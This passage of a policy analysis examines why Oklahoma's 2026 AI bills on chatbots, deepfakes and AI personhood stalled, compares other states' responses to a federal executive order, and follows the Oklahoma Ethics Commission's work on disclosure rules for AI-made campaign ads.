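House Speaker Mike Schultz, another Republican, said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about state rules that touch national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security but did not explain the concern when asked (KUER, 2026). Governor Spencer Cox had argued that protecting children from AI was the states' job. In Utah, as in Florida, the Republican governor was therefore more willing to regulate AI than his party's House leaders.

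The memo also annoyed Republicans elsewhere. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and other states to abandon such bills. They argued that state action fit conservative principles.

Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, covered companion chatbots. It would have required crisis referrals, regular reminders to minors that they were talking to AI, and parental controls. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move ahead with it, and the House passed it 68–1 on 20 February. The Senate rejected it 12–15 on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks state bills. No White House opposition to HB 438 appears in accounts of the session. Oklahoma's Senate never held a floor vote on HB 3544, so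 no senator had to go on record against it.

On the day the chatbot bill failed, Utah's legislature passed the Digital Content Provenance Standards Act as part of House Bill 276. The governor signed it on 24 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. AI companies with more than a million monthly users must embed data in the images, video and audio their systems generate, showing when and how they were made. Large social media platforms and search engines must let users see that data, as the Better Utah Institute explains. HB 276 also covers intimate images made with AI.

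Utah imposed a technical disclosure rule on private AI companies three months after Trump ordered officials to look for state laws that force such companies to disclose information. Oklahoma has no equivalent rule. The Oklahoma Watch article lists Utah among the states that held back, but mentions its disclosure rule near the end.

### Legislators who blamed the order

Legislators in Virginia, Louisiana and Missouri said openly that the order had made them delay, drop or oppose AI bills. In all three states, they were worried about broadband funding.

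Virginia is the most surprising of the three, because Democrats control its government. Del. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, said AI bills must not threaten the more than $800 million the state hoped to get from the federal broadband program. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reported that the committee postponed two chatbot bills and one on insurers' use of AI until the following year. The sponsor of one chatbot bill, Del. Michelle Maldonado, blamed the order's "chilling effect". But Hayes also required bills to fit the state's data protection law and to have money in the budget for any cost.

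Sen. Saddam Salim, a Democrat who sponsored the insurance bill, thought his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. He didn't believe his bill would have cost Virginia the money, and said the attorney general could have sued if it had. Hayes and Salim could both be partly right, since the money was a real concern but also a convenient reason to postpone a difficult bill. A committee chair's public explanation isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

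In Louisiana, six legislators from both parties said they were shelving seven bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Sen. Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on AI in health insurance decisions because it might violate the order and cost the state funding. Rep. Vincent Cox, a Republican, said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked him to drop two bills. "As much as I like the bill, rural Louisiana needs that broadband money," Cox said. Senate President Cameron Henry had spoken to the White House twice by phone.

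Louisiana's legislators filed these bills in February and March, well after Trump signed the order. According to Cox, they "started to hear the grumblings" only after that. Calls from the governor's office evidently worried them more than the order's text did.

Missouri's bill was closer to one of Oklahoma's. Sen. Joe Nicola, a Republican, wanted to prohibit legal personhood for AI, as Maynard did in HB 3546, and to bar people from marrying an AI. But he also wanted to make a person or organization liable whenever an AI system caused harm. During the debate, Republican Sen. Jamie Burger read the whole executive order aloud, according to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Sen. Jason Bean, also a Republican, said it wasn't worth risking the state's broadband funds for the bill, which stalled.

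Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to defend the bill. Meyer told him that it was too broad, that some penalties were steep and that it might limit developers too much. By April Nicola was working on an eleventh version. By Nicola's account, two senators had held up the bill before he made the call, although Mitchell's headline describes the White House as strong-arming Missouri. None of Meyer's reported objections concerned personhood, so the episode is weak evidence of how the White House would have viewed Maynard's bill.

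Legislators were giving up bills to protect money that their states might never receive. Missouri had about $900 million left because its approved construction plan cost $814 million out of a $1.7 billion allotment. The federal government had delayed its guidance on how states could spend leftover money, and Sen. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had proposed returning all of it to the Treasury.

### Bills that the White House asked states to narrow

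Tennessee's Senate Bill 2171 originally combined safety rules for advanced models with protections for children using chatbots. On 7 April its sponsor, Republican Sen. Ken Yager, told a committee that the White House had phoned that morning. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new version removed the rules for model developers and applied only to chatbots. Nebraska legislators also narrowed a transparency bill by Republican Sen. Tanya Storer after White House officials contacted them.

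The administration had a fairly consistent preference in these cases. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes it as blocking safety requirements modeled on California's while letting bills on companion chatbots proceed. Florida does not fit this pattern well, because the White House lobbied against DeSantis's bill even though it was largely about chatbots and children. The bill also covered many other subjects, and published accounts do not specify which parts officials disliked. The administration also objected to a Florida bill on data centers, Louisiana Illuminator reported, although the order's exceptions include data-center infrastructure.

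State legislators were sometimes more cautious than the White House asked, holding back bills that the child-safety exception might have covered. A Virginia committee postponed a bill by Republican senator Tara Durant to protect minors from chatbots, and Louisiana legislators scrapped one with a similar aim.

The Wall Street Journal counted at least six Republican-controlled states where the White House had lobbied against AI bills, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. They were Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. Oklahoma's absence from the list is only modest evidence that its legislators did not face the same direct pressure, because the count was a minimum and private phone calls can go unreported.

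### Republican-led states that passed chatbot laws

On 11 March, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI legislation. Within five weeks, Idaho and Nebraska had enacted chatbot laws. Georgia followed in May, and the AP's June survey also lists Iowa. On 20 March, the White House had released its framework for Congress, which supported leaving child protection to the states. Legislators who feared the order could cite the framework, which appeared before either Oklahoma chatbot bill reached the floor of its second chamber.

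The most useful comparison is Nebraska's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which began as a separate bill, LB 1185. The Nebraska Legislature's summary lists nearly the same protections for minors as the Georgia bill that SB 1521 resembled, including the limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence. Nebraska therefore adopted much the same policy that Oklahoma's Senate had passed 43–0 in March and then abandoned. Maynard's HB 3544 was stricter about companion chatbots and would have barred minors from using them. In Nebraska, a 15-year-old can still use one, but the operator must keep it from flirting with her or claiming to depend on her emotionally.

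Nebraska's legislators added the chatbot rules to LB 525, a bill on farm data that a senator had introduced at the governor's request. All 49 members voted for the combined bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026). The governor approved it on 14 April, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). It helped that Nebraska has only one legislative chamber, a system under which both of Oklahoma's chatbot bills would have gone to the governor in March.

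Both chambers of Idaho's legislature passed Senate Bill 1297, sponsored by Sen. Ben Toews, which requires operators of public chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI. For minors, the notice must stay visible, and operators must refer users who mention self-harm to crisis services, according to Ungovr's *Idaho*, a guide to state AI law. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals can't sue. The governor signed it on 31 March, but it doesn't take effect until 1 July 2027, which leaves Congress more than a year to replace it with a national rule. Idaho also passed a law on generative AI in education, so it enacted counterparts to both Oklahoma's successful schools bill and its failed chatbot bill.

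Narrow bills on child safety were a sensible strategy for a Republican state. *Energy Geography Determines Compute Geography* (Birdwell and Æ, 2026), an Oklahoma policy newsletter, described the state's targeted bills on 8 May as a better approach than Florida's comprehensive one. Its leading example, SB 1521, had received unanimous votes but died days later because no one scheduled the final vote. The experience of Idaho and Nebraska still supports the newsletter's advice about how to write a bill.

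### Democratic-led states

Outside Virginia, the order seems to have had little effect on Democratic legislatures. Connecticut passed a broad AI bill, Senate Bill 5, with two provisions that will affect companies most. Before letting anyone under 18 use a companion chatbot, its operator must program it not to encourage self-destructive behavior and must give parents tools to manage a child's use. Employers must tell workers and applicants when they are interacting with an AI system used for employment, according to the AP survey. Governor Ned Lamont had blocked similar legislation twice, Birdwell and Æ noted.

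Colorado's legislators narrowed their rules on the use of AI in important decisions and added rules on chatbots. Starting in January 2027, a company that uses AI to help decide who gets a job, a home, a bank loan or a place in school must tell the people affected. This rule replaces the 2024 discrimination law, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had wanted to weaken. On 29 May Polis signed a separate law on chatbots and children, according to Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026).

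Illinois went furthest in regulating developers of advanced AI models. Its bill requires them to have protocols for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large power outage, and to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their policies. California and New York had passed similar laws in 2025, but the audit requirement was new. The bill drew nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans. Its sponsor, Democratic Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying Illinois was "pretty independent".

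The bill was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's action in mid-June. In Illinois, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it within 60 days of receiving it, so only a veto could have stopped this one. With that much support, legislators could probably have overridden it.

Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed a law that bars grocery retailers from using AI to set individual customers' prices, according to Birdwell and Æ. Oklahoma's bill on personalized pricing by food retailers, HB 3959, never got out of committee.

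### The states compared

| State | Party control | What passed | What stalled | Stated reason for the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Republican | AI in schools; data privacy; data centers' power and water | Bills on chatbots, deepfakes, personhood and state agencies | None for most bills |
| Florida | Republican | AI Bill of Rights, in the Senate only | The same bill in the House | Perez: AI is a federal matter; no House bill for the special session |
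| Utah | Republican | Origin data in AI-made content; AI-made intimate images | Safety plans for advanced models; companion chatbots | Schultz: national security, for the safety-plan bill |
| Louisiana | Republican | Bills on AI-made sexual images of minors, in at least one chamber | Seven bills, on subjects including insurance, hiring and chatbots | Luneau and Cox: the order and broadband money |
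| Missouri | Republican | Nicola's bill still pending in April | AI liability and personhood | Burger and Bean: the order and broadband money |
| Tennessee | Republican | Ban on AI posing as a mental health professional | Rules for developers of advanced models | Yager: the White House suggested the change |
| Nebraska | Republican majority in an officially nonpartisan legislature | Chatbots and minors | Rules for developers of advanced models | None from the sponsor |
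| Idaho | Republican | Chatbots; AI in education | No major bill reported | Not applicable |
| Iowa | Republican | Chatbots | No major bill reported | Not applicable |
| Georgia | Republican | Chatbots and minors | No major bill reported | Not applicable |
| Virginia | Democratic | AI safety advisory board; study of AI in colleges | Chatbots; AI in insurance | Hayes: broadband money |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Chatbots; AI in hiring; origin data | No major bill reported | Not applicable |
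| Colorado | Democratic | Notice of AI in important decisions; chatbots | Broader 2024 law on discrimination, before it took effect | Polis: too onerous for industry |
| Illinois | Democratic | Audits of large developers, through the legislature | No major bill reported | Not applicable |

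## Why the bills stalled

In an Oklahoma Watch article that KGOU published on 18 June 2026, Andrea Eger reported that nearly all of the legislature's attempts to regulate AI had hit a dead end. The headline places this "amid" Trump's order, which suggests a connection but doesn't assert one. Eger quotes no Oklahoma official who blames the order, and she writes that it "didn't seem to discourage" states such as Illinois and Colorado.

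Eger's evidence on why Oklahoma's bills failed is essentially what two Republican House members, Maynard and Newton, told her. She could not reach Hays, and she took Governor Stitt's remarks from CNN. Most of the rest of the article is national background, much of it from the Associated Press's June survey, though Eger credits the AP only for Justine Gluck's remark about the number of bills. Her description of critics who feared "a gift to AI giants" closely follows PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (2025), where the phrase is "a favor for big AI companies".

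### A crowded Senate

Maynard blamed the Senate, where all three of his bills died. He told Eger that he'd had to do "a lot of education with people on why we need these", and added that "a lot of bills got caught up in the Senate this year".

In early May, more than 600 bills were still waiting for action in the two chambers, according to KGOU's *What's left for lawmakers as Oklahoma's 2026 legislative session winds down* (2026). But the Senate's load was not unusual. Maynard wrote in the Durant Democrat's *More than 400 House measures sent to Senate* that the House had sent over 456 measures by the March deadline. That was about 4% more than the 438 sent a year earlier, according to the Sequoyah County Times' *Over 400 bills clear Oklahoma House, head to Senate* (2025).

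There is no published count of the House bills that died in the Senate in 2025 or 2026, but the totals suggest that 2026 was fairly ordinary. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers send hundreds of measures to governor* (2026) reported that lawmakers sent Stitt about 500 bills and that he had vetoed nearly 60 of them by mid-May. HPPR's *Almost 500 bills set to become Oklahoma law* (2025) reported that 499 of the 3,273 bills filed in 2025, or 15%, became law. At that rate, about three of the 21 AI bills in the 2026 session would have become law. Only one did, but the difference is too small to mean much.

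The failure of bills that had already passed one chamber is harder to explain this way. In 2025 the House and Senate sent each other 759 bills, and roughly two-thirds of them became law. At least four House bills on AI reached the Senate in 2026, and all of them died there. Three were Maynard's. Another was HB 1782, the proposed fund for AI education, which passed the House on 12 March and then cleared a Senate committee, according to LegiPlex. If each bill independently had a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 1 in 80. The bills were not really independent, because Maynard's three went to the same committee. Even so, a full calendar doesn't seem to be a complete explanation.

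The crowding was also partly the Senate's choice. The governor and legislative leaders had announced a budget deal on 1 April, Oklahoma Senate staff wrote, so the usual spending fight did not take up the last weeks. But the Senate decided it had considered all the House bills it needed to and took off 6 and 7 May, the last two days before the deadline, according to KGOU's *The effort to adjourn the Oklahoma Legislature early gets complicated* (2026). By then, HB 3544 and HB 3546 had been waiting two weeks for a floor vote.

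The House used those two days to pass nearly everything it could, and sent many amended Senate bills back to the Senate. SB 1521, Hamilton's chatbot bill, had returned earlier, on 29 April, but now had to compete with them. The Senate's agenda on the final day had more than 50 bills and resolutions, most of them Senate bills that the House had amended. Senators sent just under 40 bills to Stitt, according to KGOU's *Sine die* (2026). SB 1521 was not among them, though it was also a Senate bill that the House had amended.

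Sen. Shane Jett, chair of the Freedom Caucus, complained that leaders had forced members to vote on dozens of measures with one day to read them. He called the early stop an election-year ploy to protect senators who would keep Paxton as leader, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers end session after a last-day speed run from the Senate* (2026). Jett was Paxton's opponent, so his account of Paxton's motives deserves some caution.

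Paxton instead maintained on 8 May that the Senate had heard every good bill from the House, according to KGOU's *Paxton responds to critics of his choice to end Oklahoma Senate work* (2026). Earlier that week he had said the caucus's priorities were finished and the remaining bills were the projects of individual lawmakers and constituents. Stitt, Senate Democrats, the Freedom Caucus and House members of both parties disagreed that the work was done.

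Paxton was talking about hundreds of bills and did not mention AI, but his remarks fit what happened to Maynard's bills better than "caught up" does. HB 3546 needed one vote and no negotiation. The Senate had time to hold that vote, but its leaders apparently did not think it was worth the time. They weren't singling out AI, either. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmakers have left the building* (2026) lists a sports betting deal that the Senate stopped and a failed effort to limit screen time in elementary schools. The screen-time proposal also concerned children and technology but was unrelated to Trump's order.

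### Too few votes, and too little confidence

HB 3299, Hays's deepfake bill, never left the House, so congestion in the Senate can't explain why it stalled. Hays told Oklahoma Voice that he had heard the bill lacked the votes to pass, but that nobody had told him specifically what members disliked. No roll call exists to check this against. Leaders can also easily tell an author that a bill lacks votes when they would rather not schedule it.

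Hostility to AI regulation is an unlikely reason the bills stalled. In February, House Speaker Kyle Hilbert told KGOU he was "very concerned" about AI and said a fake video of a candidate for governor could circulate that summer. Hays's bill would have addressed that problem, and it reached the House floor agenda while Hilbert was Speaker. Hays thought his colleagues had not yet felt the harm. He said a legislator becomes more willing to support such a bill "the moment it hits you personally", and he planned to try again after the election.

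Newton told Eger that "we hate to limit" the knowledge side of AI because people want to benefit from it. This is some evidence of a general reluctance to regulate, but Eger presents it alongside a 2025 bill that stalled before the order. Newton also thought there was "some appetite" for a law against deceptive fakes. He seems to have been describing which uses of AI he would regulate more than defending the legislature's inaction.

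Hart Brown, the AI adviser at Saxum, said in Oklahoma Business Voice that legislators were interested in AI but nervous about getting legislation wrong, and wanted to understand the technology first. Brown encouraged them to get the wording right. He predicted that some state would become "the next Delaware", where companies choose to incorporate because the law is clear and protects them and their customers.

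Maynard's remark about having to educate his colleagues supports this explanation, as does the repeated rewriting of both chatbot bills. A senator who doubts that the text is right can vote for it in March, knowing that someone will amend it, and still not want to send it to the governor in May. But the explanation fits HB 3546 poorly, because that bill was short and simple.

### Business and free-speech objections

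On 17 March the State Chamber published a summary of Madeline Mitchell's critique of HB 3544 on its site, Oklahoma Business Voice, and warned in the headline that the chatbot bills "could disrupt Oklahoma business". Eight days later the House voted 96–0 to pass a narrower version of the bill that addressed part of her criticism.

Relaying a researcher's critique is also different from lobbying. Published accounts of the session name no company or trade group that lobbied senators against HB 3544 or the other stalled AI bills, though most lobbying happens in private and would not appear there. NetChoice, an industry group, did intervene openly on another subject by asking Stitt to veto the groundwater bill, but he approved it.

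Business pressure may have added to senators' doubts about HB 3544, but the evidence supports little more than that. The Senate also left SB 1521 and HB 1782, the education fund, unfinished. If business opposition had decided the outcome, SB 1521 should have done better than HB 3544, because Mitchell praised it and it let companies keep serving minors. HB 1782 should have done better still.

Free-speech objections also apply to some of the bills more than others. They are serious for HB 3299's jail terms and HB 3544's refusal to let parents consent, but have almost no bearing on HB 3546 or most of HB 3545, which set rules for state agencies. House members may well have had the First Amendment in mind when they withheld support from Hays, but he never learned their reasons.

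### The State Chamber's poll

Voters did not push legislators strongly in either direction, judging by the March 2026 poll of more than 350 likely voters that Oklahoma Business Voice commissioned. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The site quoted only parts of the questions and did not name the polling firm.

On limits for chatbots "designed to imitate human relationships" and accessible to minors, the nearly even split hid a difference in strength of feeling:

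| View of limits on such chatbots | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20.0% |
| Somewhat support | 12.1% |
| Somewhat oppose | 24.8% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.2% |

Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents almost four to one, a gap well outside the margin of error. People who care strongly about an issue are more likely to remember how a legislator voted, so a senator had little electoral reason to block the chatbot bills.

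Oklahoma Business Voice described the poll as showing "strong support for human oversight", but respondents ranked keeping humans in charge first among several options, which doesn't show how many wanted a law. Only 29% supported requiring state agencies to disclose when they use AI to produce public material or inform important decisions, an idea close to HB 3545's reporting rules. The site did not publish the share opposed. About half of the respondents used AI tools at least a few times a month, which may be part of what Newton had in mind. The legislature was unlikely to face much public backlash for letting these bills die.

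### Maynard's bills and the order's exceptions

Maynard told Eger that he didn't believe any of his bills would have gone against Trump's wishes. According to Eger, he said that the order makes exceptions for protecting children and that none of his bills sought to regulate how businesses use AI. Whether the bills would have conflicted with the order has to be judged separately for each one.

HB 3545 is the easiest case because the order exempts a state's own use of AI. Maynard was right about this bill, and a cautious senator could have confirmed that by reading the order.

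HB 3544 fits the exception for child safety, but Maynard's other reason does not hold, because a ban on offering companion chatbots to minors, backed by penalties, is regulation of business by any ordinary meaning. A lawsuit against the bill on interstate-commerce grounds would still have looked weak. In *AI Executive Order Presentation*, slides for Vermont's legislature, Sehgal (2026) concluded that such arguments would probably fail because state AI laws don't seem to discriminate purposely against out-of-state interests. HB 3544 defined a deployer by what it offered, regardless of where it was based. The free-speech argument was a greater threat to the bill, and opponents could have made it without Trump's order.

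HB 3546 matches none of the named exceptions, but it hardly needed one because it imposed no duty on AI companies. It came closest to doing so through its effect on lawsuits. The Madill Record's *Legislation aims to curb AI* reported that Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting legal responsibility onto their software, and that he compared an AI system's status to a copier's. The bill might have denied companies a novel defence in court, but the Justice Department seems unlikely to sue to preserve that defence.

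Maynard was broadly right about the politics, but his legal position was less secure because the order's exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress, not lawsuits or grant conditions. Maynard, a Republican, also had a reason not to accuse Senate leaders of abandoning children's safety to please the president. He intends to bring back some of these ideas in new versions and will need the Senate's help next year.

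### Was it deference to Trump?

Oklahoma's record on AI bills looks much the same before and after the order of December 2025, which suggests that the order did not cause the stall. The legislature passed laws covering AI-made sexual images in 2024 and 2025 and the schools law in 2026, and broader AI bills failed in each of those years. Southwest Ledger's *More than 5,000 bills introduced in most recent legislative session* reports several more failures from before the order. A bill that would have made health insurers disclose their use of AI when they review whether to cover treatment passed a House committee 10–0 and went no further. In 2026, a Louisiana senator dropped an insurance bill because of the order, and two such bills stalled in Oklahoma, but Oklahoma's disclosure bill had failed before the order was issued.

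The 2026 votes are also hard to reconcile with a general fear of the White House. The House passed SB 1521 by 90–0 in late April, more than four months after Trump signed the order, and several other Republican-led states enacted chatbot laws that spring. But the unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because members risk little by supporting a popular bill that leaders may never bring to a final vote.

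The officials who might have been expected to defer to Trump did not talk as if they were doing so. Hilbert supported regulating AI. Oklahoma's attorney general had earlier joined other attorneys general in urging Congress not to take away states' authority over AI, according to the Madill Record. Maynard and Seifried, who chaired the technology committees in the two chambers, were both writing AI bills. Paxton, who mattered most at the end, has no reported position on the AI bills.

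Nobody is on record citing Trump's AI order as a reason to drop an Oklahoma chatbot bill. That silence means more because Oklahoma Republicans openly credited Trump on other legislation. On the session's last day, they rewrote a bill and passed it through both chambers to repeal an old law that would have raised the state fuel tax if Washington cut the federal one. Stitt praised legislative leaders for acting "to protect the President's America First agenda in Oklahoma". Legislators in Missouri and Louisiana had also been willing to cite the AI order by name, so an Oklahoma senator who wanted to drop a chatbot bill could have given it as a respectable party reason.

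The fuel-tax bill is also weak evidence for the opposite view, because it shows how quickly the Senate could move when it thought Trump's wishes were at stake. But the Senate under Paxton did not automatically follow the president's agenda. Paxton had refused to advance immigration legislation that Hilbert wanted, objecting that it would punish children for their parents' actions.

None of this rules out private pressure. MultiState lists direct political pressure on Republican allies as a White House tactic separate from the order. Much of what is known about such pressure elsewhere became public because someone talked or a memo surfaced. A call to one or two Oklahoma Senate leaders could have been enough to stall the bills, since they controlled the floor schedule and did not have to explain why they passed over a bill.

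The order could also have made legislative leaders cautious without anyone calling them. They were choosing among hundreds of bills and didn't need a strong reason to skip one, so a vague sense that Trump disliked state AI laws might have been enough. They might even have misunderstood the order, which OK Energy Today had described as blocking states from enforcing their own rules. This influence is most plausible for bills that would have regulated private companies and had little to do with children, such as HB 3959 on personalized grocery prices or the broader parts of Hamilton's SB 2085. No one has publicly explained why either bill failed.

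## May to December 2026: AI campaign ads, the governor and the Ethics Commission

In May, an outside group called Make Oklahoma Great Again ran an ad with deepfakes of Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor whom Trump had endorsed, embracing Hillary Clinton. House Speaker Kyle Hilbert had warned about this kind of fake video. Oklahoma had no law banning such ads or requiring labels on them, because HB 3299, SB 746 and the 2025 measure that Newton backed had all stalled.

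### The ads and the money behind them

The ad opens with a deepfake of Clinton on a stage while Trump pouts at a banquet table, according to the Tulsa Flyer, a local news site. A narrator accuses Mazzei of voting to take Oklahoma out of the Electoral College in favor of a national popular vote, then calls him a "Clinton lover, Trump hater" over pictures of the hug. An AI label would disclose that the hug was fake but would not address the narrator's claim.

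The group also targeted Charles McCall, a former House speaker. McCall had run an ad where he chopped a banana in half as a threat to anyone "pushing sex changes for kids". The group responded with deepfakes showing McCall with a banana in his pocket, called him "Banana Chuck" and accused him of secretly supporting what he had threatened to punish. The response parodied a real ad but also made a serious accusation, which makes it a hard case for any rule that exempts parody.

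Make Oklahoma Great Again reported $3.8 million in independent expenditures (spending not coordinated with a candidate) against Mazzei in the second quarter, including about $468,000 for mailers. Much of the material attacked his support for an aluminum smelter backed by the United Arab Emirates, so the total doesn't show how much the group spent on deepfakes. KGOU's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission, political leaders weigh future of AI-generated ads* put total spending on broadcast and digital ads in the governor's race at $34.2 million by 4 June.

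The group did not attack Attorney General Gentner Drummond, one of Mazzei's main rivals, and usually portrayed him as a heroic fighter pilot. In Ponca City Now's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission adding guardrails on artificial intelligence in campaign ads*, Mazzei's spokesman, Andrew Speno, attributed the Clinton ad to "Drummond's SuperPAC". The Drummond campaign replied that it "does not coordinate with outside groups". The praise for Drummond is as consistent with an independent group that wanted him to win as it is with Speno's theory, and published accounts offer no stronger evidence of coordination.

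Drummond's campaign also pledged not to knowingly produce or distribute deceptive AI content, and asked outside groups, including any that supported him, to do the same. The pledge allowed the campaign to use AI in ways it didn't consider deceptive. Speno said Mazzei's ads used no AI. The campaign of Chip Keating, another Republican candidate, said it voluntarily disclosed any AI in its ads.

Drummond was a target too. Focal News' *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI Disclosure Rules After Deepfake Attack Ads* (2026) describes a fabricated image of him reading from a pink diary with a Biden-Harris sticker. In May he sued Governor Stitt, the School Freedom Fund Oklahoma PAC and the Club for Growth, alleging that they collaborated on ads calling him "America's Wokest RINO" (Republican in name only). Stitt was therefore hardly neutral in the race when he first called for a law on AI ads that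 same month.

### Stitt's special session

Stitt called the Clinton ad "dishonest, swamp-style politics" and threatened to bring lawmakers back for a special session, according to NOTUS's *AI Anxiety Could Bring Back Oklahoma's Legislature*. He said he wanted to "outlaw" deceptive AI content in Oklahoma elections. In a CNN interview on 8 June he asked for less, saying his priority was a disclosure or disclaimer telling voters when content was not authentic. His press secretary, Tevis Hillis, said Stitt would "seriously consider" a special session if deceptive AI content continued.

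In late July, Stitt hosted the National Governors Association in Oklahoma City and discussed the subject with Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, which bans political deepfakes. Stitt said that using AI to confuse or lie to voters was "across the line", and Moore agreed. "We need to have some kind of regulation, especially around political campaigns," Stitt said.

He does not appear to have called the session, although AI ads were still circulating in August, which arguably met his office's condition. On 18 September, *AI in political advertising unregulated in Oklahoma* (Pryor, 2026) reported that nothing had changed as the general election approached. Timing may have been part of the problem, because an Oklahoma law without an emergency clause takes effect no sooner than 90 days after the legislature adjourns. An ordinary bill passed in late June would have missed the August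 runoff.

The December order did not stop Stitt, a Republican governor, from openly asking for a state rule on AI six months after Trump signed it. An attack on the candidate Trump had endorsed prompted the request. The order's complaint about forced disclosure concerned AI developers and deployers, whereas a rule on campaign ads would mainly bind political groups.

### The Ethics Commission takes up the subject

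The Oklahoma Ethics Commission writes and enforces the rules for state campaigns. Its executive director, Lee Anne Bruce Boone, said the commission had received complaints several months before August about mailers concerning four officeholders, only two of whom were in a current campaign. The commission's rules, most of them more than ten years old, did not mention AI.

Rule 2.57 already required outside groups to label their broadcast and internet ads. Under the text in Justia's *2019 Oklahoma Statutes* (2019), each ad must say that no candidate authorized it and give the name, address and telephone number of whoever paid for it. An AI disclosure would add another line to that notice.

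The commission began work on a rule at a special meeting on 5 June. Its chair, Justin Meek, wanted the draft to be "as stringent, limiting and prohibitive as possible", according to Murphy and Bell (2026) in *Oklahoma ethics agency to consider regulating use of AI in political campaigns*. Commissioner Adam Weintraub, who called the season's examples of AI use "malicious", liked the idea of requiring disclosure. Howard Johnson wanted standards for the disclosure's text size, time on screen and narration speed. Johnson was leaving the commission, and Mark Melton, a former judge, took a seat in July.

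Bruce Boone expected the commission to favor disclosure over regulating content. "The commission doesn't want to be the arbiter of what you can say," she told KGOU.

The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's slides for the meeting, *Special Commission Meeting* (2026), contain five pieces of sample language. All five would probably have required a label on the Clinton ad, which ran within 90 days of the 16 June primary. They differ more on flattering images, such as a heroic AI portrait of a candidate that an outside group makes a month before an election without asking him.

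| What triggers the disclosure | When it applies | Would the heroic portrait need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthetic media in a political message | Always | Yes |
| Deceptive media intended to harm a candidate and mislead voters | Within 90 days of an election | No |
| Synthetic media intended to influence an election or raise money | Always | Yes |
| A deepfake impersonating a candidate | Always for officeholders; 120 days before voting for others | Probably |
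| A digital depiction without consent, intended to injure a candidate or influence an election | Within 90 days of an election | Yes |

The broad versions are easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what an ad's maker intended. But they could require the same warning on a fabricated hug and on an AI-made sunset behind a candidate's name. If voters saw the label on nearly every ad, it would do little to help them identify the ads meant to deceive them.

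The commission also needed a definition of AI. The slides quote one from the state's revenge porn law. They also include a rule that the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals adopted in February 2026. It requires a responsible person to verify any part of a court filing that generative AI produced, and the court can impose sanctions for violations. The court had regulated one use of AI without the legislature, and the commission hoped to do the same for another.

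### Bans, disclosure and the First Amendment

Thirty-one states had laws on AI in campaigns by the summer of 2026, up from six in January 2024, and 28 of them relied on disclosure, according to the August slides in the Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026). The Tulsa Flyer also gives 31 and credits the National Conference of State Legislatures. In June the commission had said 36, a number that KGOU and Murphy and Bell repeated, but the breakdown on its slides added up to only 30. The figure of 31 is more reliable. It also equals the 28 disclosure states plus the three that the June slides list as having bans: Minnesota, Texas and Maryland, whose ban applies all year.

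In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on misleading or reckless altered content showing people saying or doing things they never did, Murphy and Bell reported. Another federal judge had rejected a California law on deceptive election deepfakes in August 2025 because of federal rules for online platforms. The commission's slides say both decisions rested on the First Amendment. Both accounts of California can be right, since the state had one law for platforms and another for people who distribute the material.

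The First Amendment usually protects even false political speech, so a state that wants to ban it needs a very strong reason and a narrowly written law. According to the Oklahoma Ethics Commission, judges have objected to vague definitions, to restrictions based on speculative harm to a candidate's chances, to burdens on satire, and to laws that let too many people sue. They have been more receptive to rules against concrete harms such as deceiving or intimidating voters.

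A disclosure requirement leaves the ad on the air. Courts have long accepted "paid for by" notices because voters benefit from knowing who is trying to influence them, and the commission hoped courts would treat an AI label the same way. The comparison is reasonable but inexact. A group's name is a plain fact, but deciding whether an image is "materially altered" takes judgment. The California and Hawaii rulings also dealt partly with speech compelled by the government, so courts might still reject a label requirement. Johnson's standards for the label's size and duration would need to be modest, since a warning that filled the screen could undermine satire as much as a ban would.

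At its 13 August meeting, the commission considered Washington State's approach. Washington allows a civil claim against someone who distributes synthetic media without the required disclosure, but it does not make AI political ads illegal. Including the disclosure is a defense. The slides also cite Washington's successful court defense of its political advertising rules against Meta. That case supports the approach only indirectly, because it concerned the state's longstanding transparency rules, not synthetic media.

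Much of the drafting was still undecided in August, when the Oklahoma Ethics Commission asked whether a rule should cover still photographs, mailers and text messages, and whether to exempt memes, news reports, debate clips and content made by volunteers. The question about mailers mattered because mailers had prompted the first complaints.

### The proposed rule on synthetic media

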